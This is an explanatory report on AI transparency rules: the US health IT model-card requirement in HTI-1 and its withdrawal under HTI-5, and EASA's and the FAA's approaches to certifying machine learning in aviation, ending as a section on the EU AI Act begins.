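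The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. According to a 2022 ONC report cited by the California Department of Justice (2026), certified software is in use at almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system and in the offices of roughly three in four physicians. ONC can therefore influence almost every American hospital by changing its certification requirements.

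| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | ONC proposes HTI-1, the rule that introduced the documents |
| December 2023 | ONC finalises HTI-1 |
| 1 January 2025 | Certified software has to provide the documents |
| April 2025 | The software makers' trade association complains to ONC about the requirement |
| 29 December 2025 | ONC publishes its proposal to remove it, in a rule called HTI-5 |
| 26 October 2026 | ONC releases the final version of HTI-5 |
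| 28 December 2026 | The removal takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* |

### The 31 attributes

HTI-1 covered predictive tools such as sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. For each tool, the software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" in nine groups. ONC also called the set a model card, and supporters compared it to a nutrition label on food.

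| Group | Number | What the developer had to state |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who made the tool and who funded it; what it produces, such as a prediction or a recommendation |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether it informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Situations in which to avoid it; known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which records the training data included and excluded; whether inputs include race, age and similar facts; how well the data represent patients and fit the intended setting |
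| Fairness in development | 2 | The approach to fairness and the steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's test data and on outside data; any studies of outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often somebody checks validity and fairness after launch; results on local data |
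| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

For some of these, including external validation and results on local data, a developer could state that no information was available. That statement would still have been useful to buyers. Hospitals that adopted the first Epic sepsis model, for example, could have taken a blank entry under "external validation" as a warning.

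The developer of the certified software had to fill in the card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that this duty applied to predictive tools supplied as part of the certified product. If another firm had made the tool, the developer had to get the information from that firm. But if a hospital bought a stroke-risk tool directly from a start-up and connected it to its records, nobody had to provide a card. The record software only had to give the hospital a place to enter the same information, if the hospital could get it.

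Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, says developers had to display the cards to clinicians at the point of care. The text of HTI-1 was less demanding, requiring plain-language access for "a limited set of identified users", which could mean the hospital's administrators or safety staff. It did not require the attributes to appear beside every score, so a nurse who received an alert might never have had the card on her screen.

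HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, keep those practices under review and publish a summary of them. HTI-5 removes these requirements as well.

### Model cards before the rule

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed model cards of one or two pages that include separate results for different groups of people. An example card in the paper, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

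Developers have often left out the parts of a model card that a cautious buyer would most want. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

Hospital software had similar gaps. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Lu, Callahan and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with 15 published guidelines on what such documents should contain. The guidelines listed 220 different items, and the median document reported 39% of those that applied to it. HTI-1 covered far fewer items, but it made them compulsory and fixed their order so that a hospital could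 compare two tools line by line.

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of whether documentation increases adoption. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately after the cards appeared. This supports the idea that better information attracts users, although downloading a free model is a much smaller commitment than using one on patients.

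### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

One of the reasons ONC gave in the Federal Register (2025) was political. When it finalised HTI-1, ONC had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and told agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. ONC noted that it had proposed the cards more than six months before the AI order was issued, but said that many of its aims had matched the order's.

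ONC's main practical argument for withdrawing the rule was that nobody seemed to use the cards. Software makers had told ONC that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for them. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

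This evidence is thin. Hospitals had the cards for less than a year before ONC published its proposal. The software makers wrote their letter about clinicians' lack of time in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began, and they were paying for the cards and wanted relief from the requirement. HTI-1 did not require developers to publish the cards, so outsiders could seldom see them, let alone study who read them. Developers could presumably have counted how often users opened the cards in their software, but the proposal includes no such count.

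ONC also withdrew its 2023 forecast that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By 2025 it had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated AI, and it said that the benefits "are not being realized". But no one could have tested the forecast by then, because hospitals rarely replace an alert within a year and researchers need longer still to measure what happened to patients.

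The final rule's main savings estimate, $1.55 billion, is also little help in estimating the cost of the model cards, because it covers every change in HTI-5. Pennic reports net savings of $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely from 2027. At the 7% discount rate that ONC used, those savings are worth 108.1 ÷ 0.07, or about $1.54 billion today, which is nearly all of the total. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven, one of which contained the model cards. When ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria, HHS estimated savings of $1.53 billion. The total hardly changed although ONC dropped more than half of the planned removals, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of any single criterion.

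Some of the burden came from a requirement unrelated to the cards. Under HTI-1, certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, even the type of a patient's phone number. Developers found this costly and doubted its value. ONC proposed to shrink the set, which it could have done while keeping the 31 attributes.

The software makers' strongest complaint was that ONC unfairly imposed strict requirements on certified record software while many other technology companies sold similar tools without them, which they called "simply unacceptable." ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike. The complaint is reasonable, and it matters to hospitals too, because a committee comparing Epic's alert with a start-up's would have had a card only for Epic's. It supports extending the requirement as much as ending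 it, but only Congress or another regulator could have extended it.

When the final rule appeared, the EHR Association (2026), which represents the software makers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Its short statement does not mention model cards.

### The objections

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but kept to its plan. In the final rule it added that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

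California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote one of the more detailed objections. His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

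Bonta's letter does not give the number of hospitals that answered. The inquiry began before the cards existed, so its findings are better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. More direct evidence of demand comes from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The California Department of Justice reports that about 90% of the more than 150 members who answered the coalition's survey rated AI transparency as important, and that 36 health systems had begun using the coalition's own model card. The second figure is more persuasive because putting a card into use takes more work than rating transparency as important.

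The letter also describes an algorithm that many American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care to represent medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A nurse who saw only the risk score could not have discovered this. A committee that read "output: expected cost of care" on a card could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, if the question had occurred to its members.

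Hospitals also have legal reasons to want the information. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. For tools in certified software, hospitals could find this directly in HTI-1's model cards. Bonta argues that ONC counted the burden on developers but ignored the burden it was passing to hospitals, which remain responsible for discrimination even if a vendor doesn't tell them what is in a model.

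He accepted that some hospitals might struggle to use the cards and wanted ONC to revise them. An inadequate or misleading card is of little use, and developers sometimes exaggerate. Bonta cites the Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. A mandatory card makes it easier to compare such claims and to hold the company accountable for them later, although someone still has to check whether they are true.

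### A card for the committee and a card for the bedside

ONC was probably right that clinicians did not read the cards. A nurse with six patients and a new alert has no time to study how the developer chose the training records, and knowing this would not help her decide whether to call a doctor. But Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters said the actual readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. HTI-1's wording about a limited set of users also suggests this.

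If those teams were the readers, a low count of openings would prove little. Suppose a hospital runs 20 predictive tools, and its AI committee reads each card once before launch and once after a yearly update. The cards would be opened about 40 times a year, while the hospital's staff may receive thousands of alerts. One of those 40 readings could keep the hospital from buying a tool that nobody had tested on outside data. A better measure would be how often a committee rejected a tool, asked for a missing test or changed a threshold after reading its card.

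This defence needs evidence too. If committees had made good use of the cards for a year, at least a few should have been able to describe a decision that changed, but neither Bonta's letter nor Nonalgorithmic's account of the comments gives an example. ONC could have surveyed a hundred hospital committees before deciding. It has shown that the cards probably did not help clinicians during care, but that was a poor test of them. Nobody has shown whether the cards helped anyone choose a tool.

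Clinicians need a much shorter document. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, designed a one-page label for a sepsis model at Duke University's hospitals. It was for the people who acted on the scores and concentrated on when to use the model, when not to, and how well it performed. For the nurse above, even a page may be too long. She could use three lines:

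- Do not rely on this score for patients under 18.
- The score is unreliable until the first blood count is back.
- On this ward, about one alert in six turns out to be sepsis.

A developer can write the first two lines, but only the hospital can write the third, because it depends on the hospital's own patients and threshold. The 31 attributes gave a committee much of what it needed to decide whether to try a tool, but a hospital would have had to do its own work before the cards could help anyone at the bedside.

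### What is public about cleared devices

ONC's suggestion that algorithm safety belongs to the FDA leaves gaps. Many of the decision-support tools in hospital records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For tools the FDA does review, such as most software that reads scans, the agency publishes a summary of each decision, where a buyer might hope to find what a model card would have contained.

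Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Information | Devices whose summaries did not report it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Size of the training sample | 53.3% |
| Demographic representation | 95.5% |

Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, and fewer than 1% gave any results for patients. A radiology department with mostly elderly patients could therefore rarely learn from the public record whether a tool would work for them. The FDA may have known much more, because the summary contains only part of the developer's confidential submission. Buyers can see that the FDA cleared a device, but often not what evidence it relied on. For most AI devices, the developer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on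 sale, which often does not require a new clinical trial.

Voluntary guidance seems to have improved disclosure only slightly. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale for how much they disclosed about the model, its data and its performance. The average was 3.3. Scores rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles of good practice in 2021. HTI-1, by contrast, required a response to all 31 of its questions.

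In Japan, researchers had trouble establishing which medical devices used machine learning at all. For *Regulatory-approved deep learning/machine learning-based medical devices in Japan as of 2020*, Aisu, Miyake and colleagues (2022) searched a database of 114,150 medical devices and had to email companies when public announcements did not make this clear. They found 11 that did, six for radiology and five for gastroenterology. These figures are not directly comparable with the American percentages, because the reviewers counted devices and did not score what their documents left out. But a hospital cannot ask about a model's training data until it knows that the product contains a model, and the FDA at least publishes a list of AI devices.

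By 2026 that list had grown to 1,357 devices, about twice as many as Lin and colleagues had examined. Thin public documentation has evidently not stopped developers from bringing products to market, although clearance does not mean that many hospitals use a device.

### Contracts, local tests and the pace of adoption

From 28 December, an American hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. It also recommends that hospitals monitor each tool themselves and record which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse.

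Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of records of software in use with Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Nonalgorithmic adds that the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, and presents this as the kind of fact that model cards existed to reveal. That seems to overstate what the cards disclosed. They named whoever had funded a tool's development, not how customers paid for it, and they covered only tools in certified record software. The reversal rate could not have appeared on any card before launch, because it came from records of the software in use.

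Contracts spread information less efficiently than a rule does. Under HTI-1, a developer with 500 hospital customers filled in each card once. Now as many as 500 hospitals may each have to ask for it, and a large hospital system is likely to get fuller answers than a small rural one. British financial firms suggested common minimum standards for AI vendors with the same difficulty in mind. The Coalition for Health AI's card could serve a similar purpose if enough buyers insisted on it.

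Developers may also leave the existing cards in place. When ONC proposed to drop its requirement for lists of patients' implanted devices, it reasoned that developers would not remove a working function, because doing so would cost money and displease customers. The same could be true of model cards. But a card needs revision whenever the model changes, and relying on an outdated card may be worse for a hospital than knowing it has none.

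Local testing is the more important safeguard, and the hospitals that most need the cards are the least likely to do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports from a 2023 survey that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from the company that supplied their record software, so HTI-1 would have applied to most of them. Only 61% of these hospitals had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have run these tests. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the healthcare sector was asking HHS for help with governance and with evaluating AI tools.

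ONC and Bonta disagree about how the changes will affect adoption, and neither offers measurements. ONC expects adoption to speed up. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it argues that cheaper certification will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. Bonta expects less transparency to slow adoption, because he thinks hospitals will adopt AI more widely if they can trust it.

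ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, before HTI-1's requirement began. These figures do not suggest that the lack of compulsory cards was holding many hospitals back, so removing the cards is unlikely to cause a sudden fall in use.

The withdrawal will probably affect hospitals differently. Hospitals that use whatever AI tools their health-record vendor supplies can continue as before, and may soon have more products to choose from. Hospitals with a committee that requires information about training data and outside tests will have to negotiate for it. They may wait months for a tool they would have approved with a model card, or give up on it. In that case, the withdrawal would slow adoption mainly among the hospitals that check most carefully.

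## Aviation: separate explanations for engineers and for crews

A hospital's AI committee and its nurses need different information about the same alert, and ONC's model cards mostly suited the committee. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accounts for such differences by asking developers of AI for aircraft and air traffic control for two kinds of explanation, one for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, and one for the pilots and controllers who use the system.

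Aviation is also a stricter test of whether poor transparency slows adoption. Many hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model before anyone had tested it independently. An aircraft maker can't put equipment into service this way, because a regulator has to approve it first. If opacity blocks approvals, we would expect regulators to cite it when they explain their decisions.

### Why ordinary software checks don't fit

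Engineers normally certify airborne software by connecting each part of the code to a written requirement. For example, a requirement might be that an alert must sound when an aircraft needs more distance to stop than the runway has left. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the two distances, and an auditor can trace the link between the requirement and that line in either direction. A line with no requirement may make the software do something nobody asked for. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, to find untested code.

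Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage reveal little about a trained model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, explain in their 2025 conference paper *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a neural network's weights, so nobody can say which requirement a weight of 0.37 fulfils. An auditor can trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but the same code could run a network built for an unrelated task, such as recognising cats. Test coverage is uninformative because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100%. For example, one photograph of a runway in sunshine would exercise the whole network without showing how it performs in fog.

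Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network responds consistently to similar inputs. But engineers have no written rule for predicting its response to an image they have not tried.

### Levels of AI and levels of harm

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which guides developers seeking approval. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The last column applies the levels to a camera that helps a small aeroplane land.

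| Level | Who decides and acts | What the camera system might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person | Mark the runway on a display |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The person, with help in choosing | Suggest abandoning the landing |
| 2A and 2B: cooperation and collaboration | The system can do both, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time | Steer towards the runway while the pilot watches |
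| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system, with a person monitoring remotely | Land while someone on the ground watches |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system alone | Land with nobody watching |

At Levels 1 and 2 the person remains accountable, as in current practice. Level 3 transfers authority to the system, so EASA would have to reconsider who is accountable for mistakes. A later EASA paper (2026) for Asian and Pacific regulators adds a Level 0 for automation that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

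A separate scale, aviation's software assurance levels, rates how much harm a failure could do, from A (potentially catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). A display that only marks the runway is Level 1A, but it could still cause a fatal crash if it marked the wrong place in low cloud.

In Issue 02, EASA said that it would initially not accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, in functions at assurance levels A or B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Developers cannot lower a network's assurance level by arguing that it is one component of a larger system.

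The effort also depends on how much people rely on the output. According to EASA, a maintenance company's AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results.

### The conditions in which a system may operate

A developer has to define the conditions under which the system may operate. EASA calls them the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for the part that contains the model. For the landing camera, they might include visibility, the height of the sun, the width of the runway, and the aircraft's distance and angle of approach.

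If the developer divides each of these five conditions into four bands, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. The training data could include many images taken in poor visibility and many taken with a low sun, but none with both. The developer then has to collect such images or exclude the combination from the domain. Excluding it narrows the deployment, and the restriction is on record before the first flight.

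Aircraft can stray outside their permitted conditions, so the system also needs a way to detect this. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, treats such detection as essential, because a developer's promises about performance on new images hold only if those images resemble the ones the developer planned for.

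### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design, and the right side runs up through the checks of the finished product against those requirements. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean added the stages of machine learning in the middle, turning the V into a W.

The W describes what EASA calls learning assurance, which is systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. The table follows the account by Cima and colleagues.

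| Stage | What developers do | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Decide what the system must do and which requirements apply to the model | The usual checks for aircraft systems |
| Data management | Collect, label and process separate data for training, validation and testing | Whether the data fit the requirements |
| Learning process management | Choose measures of success, candidate designs and training equipment | Whether everything needed for training is in place |
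| Model training | Train candidate models and select one | Which does best on the validation data |
| Learning process verification | Run the selected model on the test data | How well it handles unseen data, and where it fails |
| Model implementation | Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer | What the conversion changes |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted model | Accuracy, speed and use of memory |
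| Independent data and learning verification | Review the data again | Whether they used the data correctly throughout, and whether the data were complete and representative |
| Requirements verification | Test the whole system | Whether it meets the original requirements |

The conversion gets its own stage because developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then install it on a much smaller one. They might round the weights to save memory, and a test of the original model does not prove that the rounded version works equally well.

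Developers can also make the test less reliable. If they try 20 models on the test images and keep the best, its score will be partly due to luck. Cima and colleagues warn that such comparisons need careful control.

If a model makes no serious error in *n* independent test approaches, its developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. Ten thousand approaches without a serious error therefore support a claim of fewer than about three such errors in 10,000. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in ten million would take about 30 million such approaches. Successive frames from one landing hardly count as separate tests, because they are nearly identical.

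EASA wants developers to quantify how well a model will generalise to data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that this typically requires both extensive testing on varied data and theoretical analysis.

### Two audiences for explanations

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and at an appropriate time. Details of a model's inner workings may help its developer, but a pilot may not understand them. EASA therefore separates explainability for engineers from explainability for crews.

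| | Development and post-operations explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff, accident investigators | Flight crews, air traffic controllers |
| Objectives | Establish how inputs cause outputs; find bias, errors and the model's limits; support certification, monitoring and investigations | Help users understand and anticipate what the system does, and build their trust |
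| Information | How the model works inside | How the system came to its result |
| Level of detail | Very detailed | Whatever suits the operation |
| Timing | During development and approval, and after flights | During the operation |

On the engineers' side of the framework, the system has to record data for continuous safety monitoring and for investigating incidents and accidents. EASA's more recent proposal for formal rules would require the organisations involved to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

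Developers must also be able to reconstruct how they made each version of a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a record that extends from the raw data through each training run to the model on the aircraft. Without this record, an engineer who finds an anomaly cannot tell whether it came from a mislabelled image, a training setting or the conversion.

Building trust is a questionable goal for an explanation, because clinicians in the hospital experiments followed biased models even when they could see explanations. EASA acknowledges that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

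EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a model adequately. This does not automatically rule the system out, but EASA asks developers to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. For instance, ordinary software might compare the network's output with another instrument's reading.

### A camera landing, before, during and after

The first EASA–Daedalean report used camera-based landing guidance as its example, and EASA used it again in Issue 02. In such a system, a neural network could find the corners of the runway in each image, and ordinary software could use them to work out whether the aircraft is too high or too low. If the pilot sees the result on a display and does all the flying, the system is Level 1.

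Before approval, an engineer has to show that the images cover the permitted conditions, that the network performs well enough on images not used in training, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one the team tested. Explanation methods help explain why the network works. A heatmap, like the highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's experiment, might pick out a hangar beside the runway, perhaps because many training images came from one airport and the network learned to use the hangar as a landmark.

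The heatmap only raises the suspicion. To test it, the engineer can remove the hangar from the images and see whether the network places the runway's corners differently. If it does, the team has to retrain the network with images from other airports. The certifier should then receive the results for each set of conditions, including known failures, not just an average.

The pilot has much less time than the engineer. At 70 knots, on a normal three-degree descent, a small aeroplane 60 metres above the runway will land in about 32 seconds. A heatmap would distract the pilot at that point. The pilot needs the guidance, a clear sign of whether it is reliable, and a few words of explanation if it disappears. If the message is "camera blocked", the pilot can continue by looking out of the window, but "runway not found" may mean that the aircraft is lined up with a road. The warning also has to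 come early enough for the pilot to climb away safely.

After an accident, an investigator would want the camera images, the network's outputs, the warnings on the display, the pilot's control inputs and the exact version of the model. With these records, she could rerun the images through the same network to confirm what it did. She could also alter the images, as the engineer did with the hangar, to find out what caused its error. If the aircraft had recorded only the guidance on the display, she could not tell whether the cause was a dirty lens or a faulty network.

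This replay works only if the network has not changed since the flight. EASA's proposal excludes systems that keep learning in operation and requires developers to introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Halldale reports this as a safety limit, but it also makes investigations easier. Even so, a replay can show which parts of an image mattered without giving the investigator a rule that explains every weight.

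### From guidance to formal rules

EASA first applied its guidance to individual projects. When a company proposed to embed a neural network in an aircraft system, EASA found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) therefore set a special condition, which is an extra requirement for designs that existing rules do not cover. The condition required applicants to meet each applicable objective in the first concept paper. Explainability created extra work for applicants, but the special condition also gave them a way to get approval.

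| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | EASA publishes its first AI roadmap |
| 20 December 2021 | Issue 01 of the concept paper covers Level 1 |
| 19 April 2022 | EASA issues the special condition |
| May 2023 | EASA publishes its second AI roadmap |
| 6 March 2024 | Issue 02 adds Level 2 and refines the guidance on explainability |
| 10 November 2025 | EASA proposes its first AI regulations, NPA 2025-07 |
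| March 2026 | The comment period for the proposal ends |
| 3 June 2026 | EASA publishes proposed Issue 03 |
| 12 August 2026 | Comments on proposed Issue 03 are due |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft that EASA publishes for consultation before changing its rules. EASA says it responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for AI built into regulated products begin later than those for other high-risk systems. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it excludes Level 3.

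A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had neither issued it nor responded to the comments on the first proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA's terms of reference list a wide range of rules, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling.

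Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 and to two more techniques. These are reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and knowledge (EASA, 2026). At Level 3 the person may be remote or absent, so there may be nobody to read an explanation on a cockpit display. Transparency would then have to depend more on the explanations for engineers, the monitoring and the records.

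### The American approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has taken a less comprehensive approach than EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's method as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first". The FAA works within its existing rules and settles new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with models that stop learning once in service.

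In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Collins chose a function at assurance level D. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the data and training, and test results. The two then agreed in an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, a group that includes a Collins employee, call the project proof that developers can certify such algorithms under existing processes. That goes a little too far, since the issue paper approved only a method of compliance.

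The two regulators also emphasise different evidence. EASA builds much of its guidance around the development process, whereas the FAA worries that a joint international standard now in preparation concentrates on process at the expense of the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics that it wants applicants to address:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output
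- its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

None of the six explains how the model reached a result. The FAA still asks applicants in its roadmap to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, but the "or" leaves room for a system that a pilot can overrule without understanding it.

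The FAA's agreements with individual applicants could make it easier to approve an opaque model that performs well in tests. They also make the FAA's decisions harder to predict, because the next applicant may not know what the last one agreed to. A company that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this duplication could delay useful systems or make them too expensive, although they work for companies that would pay for it.

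The joint standard, known in Europe as ED-324, is supposed to prevent that. In 2025 its drafters planned a first release for mid-2026 that would cover only assurance levels C and D. They had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

### What regulators have approved, and what is waiting

The clearest approval is for Embraer's version of an alert for pilots who risk running off the end of a runway. In December 2025, when the system was approved, the Brazilian regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for its neural networks. The Level 1 system warns the pilot but cannot operate the controls, and its networks are "frozen", so they do not learn in service.

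In July 2026, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) reported that EASA had approved Embraer's runway overrun alert after ANAC did. Donald does not mention neural networks and ANAC does not name the E2, but both very probably describe the same system.

According to ANAC, Embraer chose neural networks because they calculate quickly and accurately while using little memory. Collins had a similar reason. Engineers can compare the Collins network with the conventional algorithm it replaces on as many inputs as they like, and the same may be true of Embraer's. This makes an opaque model much easier to check. No such algorithm exists for a network that has to find a runway in an unfamiliar camera image.

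Regulation may have encouraged adoption here. The UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems* requires such alerts on large commercial aeroplanes first certified as airworthy from 1 January 2026. The rule does not require AI, but it gives manufacturers a reason to finish developing some kind of alert.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Embraer's runway-overrun alert | Approved in Brazil by December 2025 and by EASA by July 2026 |
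| Collins's cruising-altitude adviser | FAA has agreed the method of compliance |
| Daedalean's camera-based traffic detection | Expected by early 2025, but EASA had approved no AI system by September 2025 |
| Camera-based landing guidance | Flight-tested in research by the FAA and Daedalean |
| Machine learning at assurance levels A and B | Outside what EASA initially accepts |
| Level 3 systems | EASA has proposed guidance but no rules |

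At least one forecast for the first approvals was too optimistic. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported that approval for traffic detection, which looks for birds, helicopters and other hazards in the air, was expected in early 2025. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024), EASA's AI programme manager said the framework would enable a Level 1 approval in 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first approvals by the end of that year. None of these accounts attributes a delay to explainability.

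EASA gives broader reasons for excluding the most critical functions, citing limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet several difficult objectives at the highest assurance levels. For unsupervised learning, its one example is the limits on how a model will generalise. EASA also describes a research project on methods for generalisation, complete and representative data, and robustness, but not explainability. It considers these three topics central to making AI assurance practicable.

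Engineers need so much statistical evidence partly because they cannot read the opaque network and reason about what it will do. If they could trace its behaviour to requirements, more of the ordinary certification process would apply. A heatmap or a better explanation on the pilot's display would not help with this problem, since both describe outputs for inputs that somebody has already tried.

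Opacity also affects which systems companies choose to build. EASA notes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which uses rules written by people. These applicants may avoid a long approval process by giving up a neural network, so a list of delayed approvals would not include them.

Pilots have another reason to resist the higher levels. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. The first objection would weaken if engineers learned to interpret neural networks, but the second would remain because it concerns who has authority over the aircraft. In the same article, the head of training at a flight school said that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B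 systems before 2050.

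## The EU AI Act: what developers must tell operators

An aviation regulator has to examine the evidence for an AI system before an airliner carries it. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, and for most of the stand-alone ones, nobody outside the developer's company has to examine the evidence before the system goes on sale. Operators therefore depend heavily on what the Act requires developers to tell them.

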